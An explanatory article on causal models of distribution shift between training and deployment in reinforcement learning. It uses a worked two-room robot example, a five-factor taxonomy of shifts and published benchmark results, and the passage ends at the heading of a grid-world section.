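# Causal Models of Distribution Shift Between Training and Deployment in Sequential Decision Problems

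## Decision problems, causal models and a small worked example

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situation it faces next. Examples include driving and adjusting a patient's medication from week to week. Engineers commonly train an agent in one environment, such as a simulator, and deploy it in another. Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of interaction data in the two environments. In deployment, some situations may come up more often, the same action may have different results, or the same scene may look different to the sensors.

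Causal models of distribution shift trace a difference between training and deployment to its cause. They divide the interaction between agent and environment into mechanisms, such as how states follow from actions and how sensors respond, and describe a shift by the mechanism that changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, motivate the idea with a delivery rover whose designers obtained its world model in cities with temperate weather. Elsewhere, friction, visibility or mechanical stress may differ. A conventional planner cannot identify which of these changed or why the rover now performs worse. A model with a separate part for each can represent the change in the part it affects.

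### States, actions, rewards and observations

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides a decision problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the environment is in some state. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

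A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write this dependence as p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of next state s′ and reward r given state s and action a. A full description also needs the distribution of initial states for episodes, where an episode is one run from reset to finish. If the past also matters, a modeller can in principle include it in the state, as Schulte and Poupart (2024) point out in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*.

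The two-room robot is an MDP small enough to work through by hand. The robot is always in either the left or the right room, and it starts in the left room with probability 0.7. Its two actions are "switch", which moves it to the other room with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is, and "stay", which always keeps it in place. It gets a reward of 1 if it ends the step in the right room and 0 otherwise. For now, a camera reports the robot's room without error.

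Take the policy "switch if the camera shows left, otherwise stay". An episode of one step can then go three ways:

- The robot starts left and switches successfully, with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and earns 1.
- It starts left and the switch fails, with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and earns 0.
- It starts right and stays, with probability 0.3, and earns 1.

The expected reward is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93, and no other policy does better here. A robot that always stays earns 0.3 on average, and one that always switches earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Using the camera well therefore adds 0.27 per step over always switching.

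The agent aims to maximize its return, the sum of the rewards over several steps, usually with later rewards multiplied by growing powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected return, which the Bellman equation computes backwards from the last step. The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With γ = 1 and one step remaining, the left room is worth 0.9 and the right room 1. With two steps remaining, the left room is worth 0.9 × (1 + 1) + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9) = 1.89 and the right room 2, so the value of the policy over two steps is 0.7 × 1.89 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.923.

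All of this assumes that the agent knows the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it instead receives an observation o of the state s with probability p(o | s). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought POMDP techniques from operations research into artificial intelligence. Earlier observations and actions carry information about the present state, and the agent can summarise them in a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Suppose somebody covers the robot's camera when its belief that it is in the left room is 0.7. After one "switch" with no new observation, that belief falls to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, so the best second action is to stay.

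With a perfect camera, the observation equals the state and the two-room robot is an ordinary MDP. Keeping the observation as a separate variable is still useful because the camera can develop a fault while the rooms, the motor and the reward stay the same.

### One time step as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that specify how each variable arises from its causes and independent noise. In the notation of Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, each variable has an assignment

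X := f(PA, U),

where PA (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of X and U for a random term that covers everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks a direction. The right-hand side produces the left, and one may not turn the equation round as one could in algebra. An arrow from each parent to each child gives the causal graph, which must contain no cycles.

According to *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of causal frameworks, some writers use "structural causal model" for the equations alone, and others use it only when the noise terms are independent of each other. The second definition matters here because independent noise lets the joint distribution of all variables split into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes.

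One time step of a POMDP has five variables: the state S, the observation O, the action A, the next state S′ and the reward R. Its causal graph consists of these arrows:

```
S  ──>  O  ──>  A
S  ──>  S′ <──  A
S, A, S′  ──>  R
```

There is no arrow from S to A because the agent has access to the state only through its observation. An agent with a memory would also need an arrow from that memory into A. The equations for the two-room robot are as follows, where U₁ and U₂ are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1.

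| Variable | Equation for the two-room robot |
|---|---|
| State S, at the start of an episode | left if U₁ < 0.7, otherwise right |
| Observation O | S |
| Action A | switch if O = left, otherwise stay |
| Next state S′ | the other room if A = switch and U₂ < 0.9, otherwise S |
| Reward R | 1 if S′ = right, otherwise 0 |

The corresponding factorization is

P(s, o, a, s′, r) = P(s) × P(o | s) × P(a | o) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(r | s, a, s′).

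Wibowo and colleagues derive nearly the same expression from the chain rule of probability, with two simplifications. The next state is independent of the observation given the state and action, and the reward is independent of the observation given the state, action and next state. Their action factor is more general because the action can depend on the state as well as the observation.

Larger problems require a finer division. Ceriscioli and Mohan's "causal POMDP" describes the state by several variables, each with its own transition mechanism. In the rover example, road friction can then change without changing the part of the model that governs visibility.

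A mechanism is the part of a causal model that produces one variable from its direct causes. An intervention is a change to one mechanism that leaves the others as they are. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish hard interventions, which set a variable to a constant, from soft ones, which change its distribution and may preserve some of its dependence on its causes. An intervention need not be deliberate. Wear in a motor is a soft intervention on the robot's next-state mechanism, as an engineer's adjustment would be.

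The formal effect is the same in every case, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) writes it as a product with one new factor and the others unchanged. Ceriscioli and Mohan define a family of soft interventions of this kind, in which the old mechanism runs first and a table of probabilities then remaps its result. Suppose the floor now slopes, so that a robot that would have ended in the right room rolls back into the left one with probability 0.2. This changes the factor P(s′ | s, a) and leaves the other four as they were. A switch from the left room now succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, staying in the right room works with probability 0.8, and the value of the policy falls from 0.93 to 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.744.

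Hard interventions show why causal models need more than ordinary conditional probability. Schulte and Poupart give the example of visits to the doctor, which are correlated with illness even though avoiding the doctor doesn't cure it. For the two-room robot, too, observing an action and forcing it give different probabilities. Among the steps in which the robot switches, it ends in the right room 90% of the time, written P(s′ = right | a = switch), because its policy switches only from the left room. If an experimenter forces it to switch regardless of what the camera shows, it ends in the right room only 66% of the time, written P(s′ = right | do(a = switch)). The two probabilities differ because the starting room affects both the action and the outcome. Conditioning on the starting room removes the difference. From the left room, a switch succeeds with probability 0.9 whether the robot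 chose it or an experimenter forced it.

### Why a mechanism is more than a conditional probability

Any joint distribution can be split into conditional probabilities in many ways, most of which don't reflect how the data arose. For example, we can use the robot's records to compute the probability that it started in the left room given that it ended in the right one, which is 0.63 / 0.93, or about 0.68. This statistic is correct and could help us guess where the robot had been, but it doesn't describe a mechanism, so it can change when another part of the system changes.

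Now suppose the robot starts in the left room with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7, and nothing else changes. It ends in the right room with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.97. The backward probability, the chance that a robot that ended in the right room started in the left, drops to 0.27 / 0.97, or about 0.28. The forward probability, the chance that a switch from the left room succeeds, is still 0.9 because the motor is unchanged. A forward model therefore needs only its starting probability corrected, while a backward model, built from the distribution of final rooms and the backward probabilities, needs corrections to both parts.

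Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The altitudes of the stations differ between the countries, but the way in which altitude produces temperature should be close to the same, so the distribution of temperature given altitude carries over and the distribution of altitude given temperature does not. They state the general assumption as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which has two sides. Changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. In the robot's case, learning where episodes begin should teach nothing about the reliability of the motor. (The further hypothesis that a change of environment usually alters only a few mechanisms, known as sparse mechanism shift, builds on this one.)

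The assumption predates machine learning. Schölkopf and colleagues trace it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who supposed that one could change a single structural equation and leave the rest unchanged. *Causality in the human niche* calls it modularity and treats it as foundational. For example, turning on a hose wets the ground but does not change how rain wets it.

The principle is still an assumption, and whether it holds depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a weak battery both slows the robot's motor and dims its camera. In a model without the battery, two mechanisms change together and the principle looks false. If the model includes the battery's charge as a variable, with arrows to the next state and to the observation, only the mechanism that determines the charge has changed. Data alone may not settle which model is right. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic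 Models of Change*, notes that more ambitious causal questions require stronger assumptions, many of which cannot be tested directly.

Independence also does not make a mechanism permanent. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe causal invariance as the principle that mechanisms remain stable across environments, and conclude that a policy based solely on causal predictors is inherently robust to distribution shift. This conclusion is stronger than independence supports. Independence implies that a new starting distribution will not by itself damage the motor, but the motor could still fail for another reason. A policy that relies on the motor would then do worse, even though the motor is a cause of where the robot ends up.

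*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) states that if only the distribution of a cause changes, there is no reason to expect the mechanism from cause to effect to change, but warns that the learned prediction rule may still need adapting. A model fitted to finite data tends to be accurate where the data were dense. If the inputs move to a region that was rare in training, the model may be inaccurate there even though the true mechanism is the same.

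### Why acting is harder than predicting

The standard theory of statistical prediction assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A classifier that mislabels a photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so changing the agent's policy is enough to change the data.

In the two-room example, changing only the robot's policy can greatly change the distribution of states. Suppose an episode lasts several steps. The probability that the robot is in the left room is 0.7 at the start of the first step, 0.07 at the start of the second and 0.007 at the start of the third, because each step moves nine tenths of the remaining cases to the right. Under the policy "always stay", the probability would be 0.7 at every step. The recorded states would therefore differ greatly even though the environment is identical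 in the two cases. Some learning systems store past experience and shuffle it before training, which Schölkopf and colleagues describe as a way to make the problem approximately fit the independence assumption. Shuffling breaks up the order of the data, but the stored experiences still come from whatever policies the agent was following when it collected them.

For this reason Wibowo and colleagues count a difference in the data as a distribution shift only if at least one of the processes that generate the interaction has changed. A difference that comes only from the agent's learning does not qualify. In their example, obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The obstacles' positions keep changing, but a shift occurs only when the rule changes, for instance to two cells per step. This definition is narrower than the usage in much of the literature, where "distribution shift"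 often covers the gap between the data an agent learned from and the situations its improved policy leads it into. Its advantage is that it separates two problems with different remedies, since repairing the environment model will not help if the model was already right.

An agent that learns from its own experience has access to the causes of its choices. Schulte and Poupart prove that, under this condition, the probabilities it estimates conditional on what it observes also describe the effects of its actions. This result can fail to hold for logs of someone else's decisions, because the logs may omit a confounder, which is a cause of both the logged action and its outcome.

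The other difficulty is that a change to one mechanism affects the data at many steps. Only the first state of an episode comes from the starting distribution. The same transition mechanism generates every later state. For example, the motor might weaken so that "switch" succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, while nothing else changes.

| Step | Chance of starting the step in the left room: before / after | Expected reward: before / after |
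|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.93 / 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.07 / 0.35 | 0.993 / 0.825 |
| 3 | 0.007 / 0.175 | 0.9993 / 0.9125 |

By the second step, the camera shows "left" five times as often as before and the robot chooses "switch" five times as often, although neither the camera nor the policy has changed. Someone monitoring only the images would suspect the camera or the building, while someone monitoring only the actions would suspect the software. Only one term in the factorization has changed, P(s′ | s, a), and comparing what happens after the same action in the same room traces the change to the motor.

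## The five parts of an interaction that can change

We could trace the robot's trouble to its motor because only one factor of the joint distribution had changed. Wibowo and colleagues build on this observation to classify each shift with two labels, one for the factor that changed and one for when it changed.

### From the chain rule to five factors

The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution of several variables into conditional probabilities, adding one variable at a time. For the order state, observation, action, next state, reward, it gives

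p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, o, a) × p(r | s, o, a, s′).

This factorization holds for any five variables, whether or not they describe an agent and its environment. The two independence assumptions from the previous section each remove the observation from one factor. The Markov property turns p(s′ | s, o, a) into p(s′ | s, a), and the definition of the reward mechanism turns p(r | s, o, a, s′) into p(r | s, a, s′). The result is the robot's factorization with p(a | s, o) in place of p(a | o).

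The two-room robot satisfies both assumptions, since its motor works equally well whatever the camera shows and its reward depends on the room where it ends up. The reward assumption would fail if the owner based the reward on the camera image. A camera fault could then change the reward even if the robot ended up in the same room, and a modeller would have to keep o in the last factor or include the image in the state.

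The action factor includes the state even if the agent has no direct access to it, because memory of earlier observations can link the action to the state. Wibowo and colleagues treat all such memory as internal to the policy.

The factor p(s) is set separately only at the start of an episode, because the transition mechanism produces every later state. The next observation doesn't need its own factor, because the same observation mechanism produces it from s′ one step later.

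### The five shifts

Wibowo and colleagues attach a "generating function" to each factor, which serves as its mechanism. A change in any of the five produces its own kind of shift. The table gives one example of each for the robot, which keeps its policy of switching when the camera shows left and staying otherwise. Its expected reward over one step was 0.93 before the change.

| Shift | What changes | Example | Expected reward after |
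|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-state shift | The state in which episodes begin | The robot starts in the left room with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Observation shift | The observation of a given state | Dirt makes the camera show the wrong room with probability 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Policy-implementation shift | The action that the same policy parameters produce | A new processor cuts off all decimals | 0.615 |
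| Dynamics shift | The next state after a given state and action | "Switch" succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Reward shift | The reward for a given state, action and next state | The owner pays for ending in the left room instead of the right | 0.07 |

In the policy-implementation example, suppose the robot stores the expected reward of each action and picks the action with the higher number. In the left room, the numbers are 0.9 for switching and 0 for staying, and in the right room, they are 0.1 and 1. The new processor reads 0.9 as 0, so in the left room the two actions tie and the robot picks each with probability 0.5. The expected reward is now 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.615, although the stored numbers have not changed.

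Wibowo and colleagues list quantization (computing with a coarser set of numbers), numerical precision, pruning and hardware execution as sources of this shift. Pruning fits this list poorly because it removes some of a network's parameters, and the definition depends on separating the parameters from how a machine runs them.

In the first row of the table, starting more often in the right room raises the expected reward, so "shift" here means any difference, including a helpful one. In the last row, the robot moves as it did before, but the best policy has reversed. Staying in the left room and switching from the right one would now earn 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97.

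Several mechanisms can change at once. Wibowo and colleagues argue that these changes cannot cancel out in the full joint distribution, because each mechanism governs a different part of the interaction. Changes can hide each other only when some variables are not recorded, for example when a mirrored camera offsets a new starting distribution.

### When the change occurs

The robot's motor could weaken while it is in storage after training, or it could weaken one afternoon in the middle of a job. The same factor changes in both cases. Wibowo and colleagues therefore record the timing separately, as the "interaction regime":

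- In the out-of-distribution regime, the agent trains under one condition and faces another in evaluation or deployment.
- In the non-stationary regime, the change happens during ongoing interaction.
- In the combined regime, training and deployment differ, and conditions also change within at least one of them.

A full description of a shift specifies the regime and each mechanism that changed. Wibowo and colleagues describe eleven published experiments this way. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) altered masses and friction at evaluation, which is an out-of-distribution dynamics shift. Padakandla and colleagues (2020) switched transition probabilities and reward functions while the agent was learning, so two mechanisms changed in the non-stationary regime. Muratore and colleagues (2021) used trials on a real pendulum to correct their simulator between rounds of training, then tested the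 final policies on the real system without further learning. This regime is combined because conditions changed during training and again at evaluation.

An agent may adapt in any of these regimes. RL², a method from 2016, trains a network with memory in small mazes and tests it in unfamiliar and larger ones. The network's parameters stay fixed during the test, but its memory lets it improve over several attempts at the same maze. Wibowo and colleagues still classify this case as out-of-distribution because the mazes changed between training and testing.

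### Differences that do not count as shifts

Wibowo and colleagues define a shift by comparing two conditions under the same policy parameters. Changes caused by the agent's own learning therefore don't count as shifts, and neither does the movement of obstacles that follow one fixed rule.

The definition also excludes the gap between an offline dataset and the behaviour of a policy trained on it. Suppose engineers record a robot that always stays put, then use the records to train one that switches when the camera shows left. The new robot switches in 70% of its first steps, but the records contain no switches. It therefore depends on effects that nobody has measured, even though the rooms, the motor and the camera have not changed. Wibowo and colleagues call this a coverage gap and leave its relation to the five shifts for future work.

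The first version of the paper separated environment-driven shifts from agent-driven ones and counted policy updates as agent-driven. Under that definition, almost every training run contains a shift, because almost every run updates the policy. The later definition doesn't count policy updates as shifts, so two agents with different learning histories can share one description of what happened to their environment.

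The boundary is harder to draw when several agents learn at once. If a second robot learns to push the first one back into the left room, the first robot's switches succeed less often. This is a dynamics shift if we model only the first robot, because the second is then part of its environment. If we model both robots jointly, it is a learning update and no shift has occurred. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation depends on which model one uses.

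### Two other ways to divide up changes

In *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme that describes each disturbance by the element of the MDP it affects: the set of states, the set of actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function or the distribution of starting states. They started from the problem that a trained agent returns an action however unfamiliar its situation is, and found that terms such as "domain adaptation" and "robustness" can be interpreted in several ways when applied to such cases.

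Haider and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle in a warehouse that must reach a destination without collisions. The hazards include workers, other robots, a changed layout, multiple goals, an unusual starting position, malfunctions and noisy sensors. They trace each hazard to one or two elements, and argue that this makes it easier for engineers to detect and handle.

Three of the elements in Haider and colleagues' scheme match factors in the later scheme by Wibowo and colleagues. The sets of states and actions do not, because they define what is possible, whereas factors specify how probable it is. In the older scheme, a new kind of obstacle adds to the set of states. In the later one, it appears when the starting distribution or the transition mechanism gives positive probability to a state that used to have none. The older scheme also has no separate observation function,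 so it has to group sensor noise with some other kind of change. It omits timing and changes in numerical precision. Both groups describe known disturbances and treat finding the source of an unknown one as a separate problem.

Run and Ding (2026) make a finer division in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey. In in-context reinforcement learning, a model keeps its parameters fixed and adapts by using the history of interaction in its input. Run and Ding ask which parts of that history are still a valid guide after the environment changes. They classify a change by its source, its pattern over time and how easily the agent can observe it. For example, a motor that weakens every cold morning, with no sensor for temperature, would be "dynamics/recurring/latent".

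Their sources of change overlap with the five mechanisms but do not match them one for one. The right-hand column below shows where each source would fall under Wibowo and colleagues' definitions.

| Source of change in Run and Ding | Corresponding mechanism |
|---|---|
| Reward or preference | Reward |
| Dynamics | Dynamics |
| Observation | Observation |
| Action semantics, where a familiar command has a new effect | Dynamics |
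| Instructions or tool interface | Initial state, observation or dynamics, depending on the item |
| Task distribution | Initial state, if the task is part of the state |
| Behaviour policy behind stored examples | None, if the examples count as the agent's memory |
| Horizon or resources, such as episode length or context length | Mostly none, though a shorter context could be a change of policy implementation |

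The survey's extra categories are useful for deciding how to adapt. If somebody swaps the robot's two command names, the robot can correct its old records by swapping the names in them. If the motor weakens, relabelling can't correct the records. The five-part scheme classifies both changes as dynamics shifts. However, the survey's categories overlap, as Run and Ding themselves point out, so one change can fit several of them.

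Run and Ding's time axis is also more detailed. It separates abrupt changes from recurring ones, which Wibowo and colleagues group together in the non-stationary regime. The difference matters because forgetting old evidence quickly is useful after an abrupt change, but when changes recur, it is useful to keep that evidence for when the old conditions return. However, Run and Ding leave out some cases that Wibowo and colleagues include. If conditions change only between episodes and the agent receives a clear description of each new task, Run and Ding consider this a test of generalization, not of adaptation to change.

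### What makes the factorization causal

The first version of the paper by Wibowo and colleagues was titled *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. The title no longer includes "causal-origin". The term is open to question because the chain rule works for five variables in any of their 120 possible orders, whether or not the order is causal.

Which factors change depends on their order. If the reward comes before the next state, the last two factors are p(r | s, a) and p(s′ | s, a, r). When the robot's motor weakens, the probability of a reward after a switch from the left room falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The other factor stays the same, because a robot that has earned a reward is still certain to be in the right room. An engineer using this order would see only the reward factor change and might wrongly conclude that the owner had changed the rewards.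 If the owner does start rewarding the left room instead, both factors change, even though the motor is fine. In the original order, each of these changes affects only the factor that describes what changed.

Time helps in choosing the order. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025) names temporal ordering and the ability to act on an environment as the two most powerful sources of information about causal relationships. The state comes before the action, and the action before the next state. But in an MDP the next state and the reward arrive together, so time alone can't tell us which comes first. In the robot example, we have to know that the owner checks which room the robot is in before giving the reward.

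Variables in the right temporal order can still have a hidden common cause. For example, a weak battery can both dim the camera's image and slow the motor. A dim image then helps predict that a switch will fail, even when the room and the action are known. Because p(s′ | s, o, a) still depends on the observation o, the first independence assumption fails until the modeller adds the battery's charge to the state.

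Memory creates a similar difficulty for the action factor. A robot that remembers having just switched behaves differently from one that doesn't. If the motor weakens, that memory coincides with the left room more often than before. The probability of an action given the room and the image can therefore change even though the processor runs the same program. To distinguish this from a policy-implementation shift, the modeller has to include the memory as a variable.

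Calling the five factors causal adds the claim that someone could change one generating function and leave the other four as they were. Such a change is an intervention in the sense of the previous section, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) likewise treats a distribution shift as an intervention on the process that generates the data. A generating function also covers actions that the agent never takes. For example, the robot's motor has some probability of moving it out of the right room on command, even if the robot always stays there and so produces no data about that probability.

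A simulator can be built so that changing one function leaves the others unchanged. Wibowo and colleagues ran their own experiments in a small grid world because they could modify each function there independently. In a real warehouse, whether a new motor affects the camera is an empirical question. The word "causal" in the original title was therefore a claim about the system under study, and the algebra provides no evidence for or against it.

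### Hard cases

Noise in the robot's actions is a simple example of a change that can be classified in more than one way. One test in Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark Gu and colleagues published in 2025, adds random noise to the action after the policy has chosen it. Wibowo and colleagues classify this as a dynamics shift, because they take *a* to be the action before the noise. But elsewhere in the same paper they describe the action factor as the distribution of the executed action, which would make the noise a change in policy implementation.

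Suppose a loose cable in the two-room robot loses one "switch" command in ten, and the robot stays where it is when that happens. If a is the command that the software sends, a switch from the left room now succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the dynamics have shifted. If a is the command that reaches the motor, a switch still succeeds with probability 0.9, but the robot sometimes stays when it should switch. The expected reward is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 = 0.867 under either description, and the repair is the same. Anyone comparing two reports of such a fault needs to know where each team measured the action.

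A new robot arm affects more than one mechanism. Yuan and colleagues (2023) included this case in RL-ViGen, a benchmark for policies that act on images, where a policy trained on one make of arm has to control two others. The controller accepts the same commands, but a different arm can turn the same command into a different movement, which is a dynamics shift. The camera also sees a different arm. Wibowo and colleagues classify this as an initial-state shift rather than an observation shift, because they count the arm's appearance as part of the state at the start of the episode.

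They treat other visual changes in the same way:

- Weather that stays fixed throughout an episode in a driving simulator is an initial-state shift, and so is a new road layout.
- A light that moves during the episode, or a video playing in the background, is a dynamics shift.
- A change in the camera's position, orientation or field of view is an observation shift.

Wibowo and colleagues separate these changes by whether the scene changed or the way of seeing it did, although a designer of vision systems might group them together because they all alter the pixels that the policy receives. Their choice affects what a survey of the literature finds. None of the eleven experiments they classify is labelled an "observation shift", although one tests policies against new background colours. That experiment would have counted as an observation shift if they had left the background out of the state.

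Reward shifts raise a different problem because many agents are trained with a reward, then deployed with a frozen policy and no reward signal. If the owner of such a robot comes to prefer the left room, the robot's movements, images and actions will stay the same, so the shift cannot be detected from its records. Only the reward changes, and the owner could calculate it but may never do so. The shift affects behaviour only if learning continues, because the new reward then shapes later versions of the policy.

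Robust-Gymnasium's reward test adds noise to the reward during training and then evaluates the policy without noise. Wibowo and colleagues discuss this test separately from those for observation and action noise because it compares policies that were trained differently. The test does not measure how a shift affects the performance of a single fixed policy.

### The label depends on the choice of state

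A lamp in the left room shows how much the labels depend on what counts as state. The lamp is always on during training, but in deployment it is off throughout one episode in five. When it is off, the camera shows "right" even if the robot is in the left room.

If the state consists of the room alone, this is an observation shift, because the probability that the camera shows "left" in the left room has fallen from 1 to 0.8. If the state also includes the lamp, the camera's behavior is unchanged, since it would have shown "right" in a dark left room before too. The probability that an episode begins with the lamp off has changed, so this is an initial-state shift. If the lamp could fail during an episode, it would be a dynamics shift. The expected reward for a single step is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.804, whether or not the state includes the lamp.

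However, when two descriptions give different labels, we can sometimes rule one out by checking whether each satisfies the independence assumptions behind the factorization. A state containing only the room violates these assumptions over two steps. Suppose the robot is in the left room at both steps and the camera showed "right" at the first. The lamp must be off, so the camera is certain to show "right" again. A model with only the room in its state gives this a probability of 0.2, because it treats each image as an independent draw. Adding the lamp to the state removes the error.

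When several descriptions pass this check, people can compare their labels only if they use the same variables. Anyone who claims that a policy is "robust to observation shift" needs to specify what belongs to the state, or a reader may assume the claim covers weather and lighting that nobody tested.

### Changes to a language-model agent

The same questions arise for an agent built on a language model. Take one that fixes faults in software. Its state includes the user's request, the files and whatever its tools can reach. Its observation is the text in the model's input, and its action is the text that the model produces, including commands to tools. The reward is the score that a grader, either a person or a program, gives to the result. With these choices, five common changes fall under five different headings:

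- **User requests:** If people start to bring other kinds of problem, the distribution of opening requests has changed, which is an initial-state shift. If they open with the same requests but answer the agent's questions differently, the dynamics have changed.
- **Prompt format:** A new template presents the same request and files as different text. This is an observation shift.
- **Tools:** If a command that used to archive a file now deletes it, the same action in the same state has a new result, which is a dynamics shift. An update that only changes how the tool displays its results is an observation shift.
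- **Grader:** A stricter grader gives a lower score to the same work. This is a reward shift.
- **Numerical precision:** If the operator runs the same model with coarser numbers to save money, the same input can produce different text. This is a policy-implementation shift.

Run and Ding put system instructions, user constraints, tool definitions, the state of websites and the format of feedback into one category because an agent's memory of any of them can go out of date. The five-part scheme separates them, which is more useful to an engineer deciding what to repair.

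The labels again depend on how the system is set up. When an agent sees the grader's score before trying again, that score is part of the state for the next attempt. A stricter grader then changes the transition mechanism as well as the reward.

Replacing the model with a newer one is not a shift under this definition, because the policy's parameters are different. Users may notice a larger change in behaviour than any loss of precision would cause, but an operator who wants to record the replacement has to do so separately from the five shifts.

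## How agents fare under each type of shift

Wibowo and colleagues examine how much a change in each mechanism reduces performance, and whether a policy that copes with one kind of change will cope with another. They reanalyse published tests of frozen policies, which learn nothing after the change, and run their own experiment with agents that keep learning.

### New colours and a moved camera

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained policies in one fixed scene to act on camera images, then tested them in altered scenes without further training. One group of tasks uses Adroit, a simulated robotic hand that has to open a door, use a hammer and handle a pen. The alterations included new colours and textures (an initial-state shift in the five-part scheme), a moving background with moving lights (a dynamics shift), and a camera with a new position, angle and field of view (an observation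 shift). The table gives success rates for five of the methods under the hard version of each shift, averaged over the three tasks.

| Method | End of training (approximate) | New colours | Moving background and lights | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 56% | 16% |
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| SRM | 67% | 37% | 34% | 13% |
| SVEA | 51% | 23% | 20% | 9.9% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 1.2% | 22% |

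PIE-G and SGQN have similar scores in training, but PIE-G does much better when colours change and SGQN does much better when the camera moves. PIE-G processes images with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Yuan and colleagues credit this with helping it pick out fine detail in unfamiliar colours. SGQN learns which pixels matter for its decision. They think this makes it more aware of the shapes and relative positions of objects, which would help when the camera moves. VRL3, which has no special protection against visual change, has the best training score but fails completely under new colours.

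The end-of-training figures are less certain than the others. Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning curves with a digitizing tool and averaged the values over the last tenth of training, so any percentage loss calculated from them is approximate. The reversal between PIE-G and SGQN doesn't depend on them.

Reading the swap in rank between PIE-G and SGQN as a difference between mechanisms depends on how the shifts are labelled. Yuan and colleagues treat new colours as a change in what the agent observes, just like a moved camera, so under their labels the two methods swap ranks within a single type of shift. The results then still show that a policy can be robust to one visual change and fragile under another, but not that the five-part scheme divides the shifts correctly.

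The driving tests in the same benchmark suggest that the scheme is too coarse to predict performance. New weather and new road layouts both count as initial-state shifts, but agents did far worse on the new roads. SVEA had a return of about 90 at the end of training, 98 in easy weather and 3.3 on new road layouts. The corresponding returns for SRM were about 92, 90 and 13. Good results in easy weather are therefore not enough to show robustness to initial-state shifts in general.

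A method can also have a small relative loss because it performed poorly before the shift. Wibowo and colleagues single out a method called DrQ because its worst loss in the driving tests is 58%, while every other method loses more than 85% in at least one test. But DrQ's return at the end of training was only about 38, less than half that of most other methods. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had collapsed into choosing much the same actions whatever the image showed. If so, changing the images would have little effect on its performance.

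Other conditions change several mechanisms at once. In the robot-arm test from the previous section, all seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their return, but the scores don't separate the effect of how the new arms move from the effect of how they look.

### Noise in observations, actions and rewards

The second benchmark gives cleaner comparisons because it adds noise at one point at a time. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning method, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. According to a table by Wibowo and colleagues, the policy had a return of 5751 without noise. Observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut this to 901, and action noise of the same size cut it to 3790. At 0.15, the return was 616 with observation noise and 3072 with action noise.

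An error of 0.10 in a joint angle and an error of 0.10 in a motor command are different physical quantities, so they are not necessarily equally severe. Comparing results at the same noise level therefore doesn't show that observation shifts do more harm than dynamics shifts, which include action noise in their scheme.

In the two-room robot example, such a ranking reverses when the size of one shift changes. Earlier, the expected reward was 0.75 with a camera that showed the wrong room with probability 0.2, and 0.65 with a motor whose success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.5, so the motor fault looked worse. But the motor's success rate fell by 0.4, twice the camera's error rate. If it falls by only 0.2, the expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.79, and the camera fault is worse. Even this comparison doesn't match the shifts in size, because there is no common scale for changes in the two mechanisms.

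The damage from noise also depends on training. Gu and colleagues found that performance fell faster when noise appeared only in testing than when the agent had also trained with it. A return measured after a shift therefore reflects both the policy and how it was trained.

In the reward test, which has noise only during training, policies trained with noise of 0.10 and 0.15 had returns of 6812 and 6351, compared with 5751 for the policy trained without noise. Gu and colleagues suggest that training with disturbances may help, but they generally used three random seeds for single-agent tests, which is few for a difference of 10% to 18%. These gains can't be ranked alongside the losses above because the test compares differently trained policies.

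### Changing one mechanism at a time in a grid world

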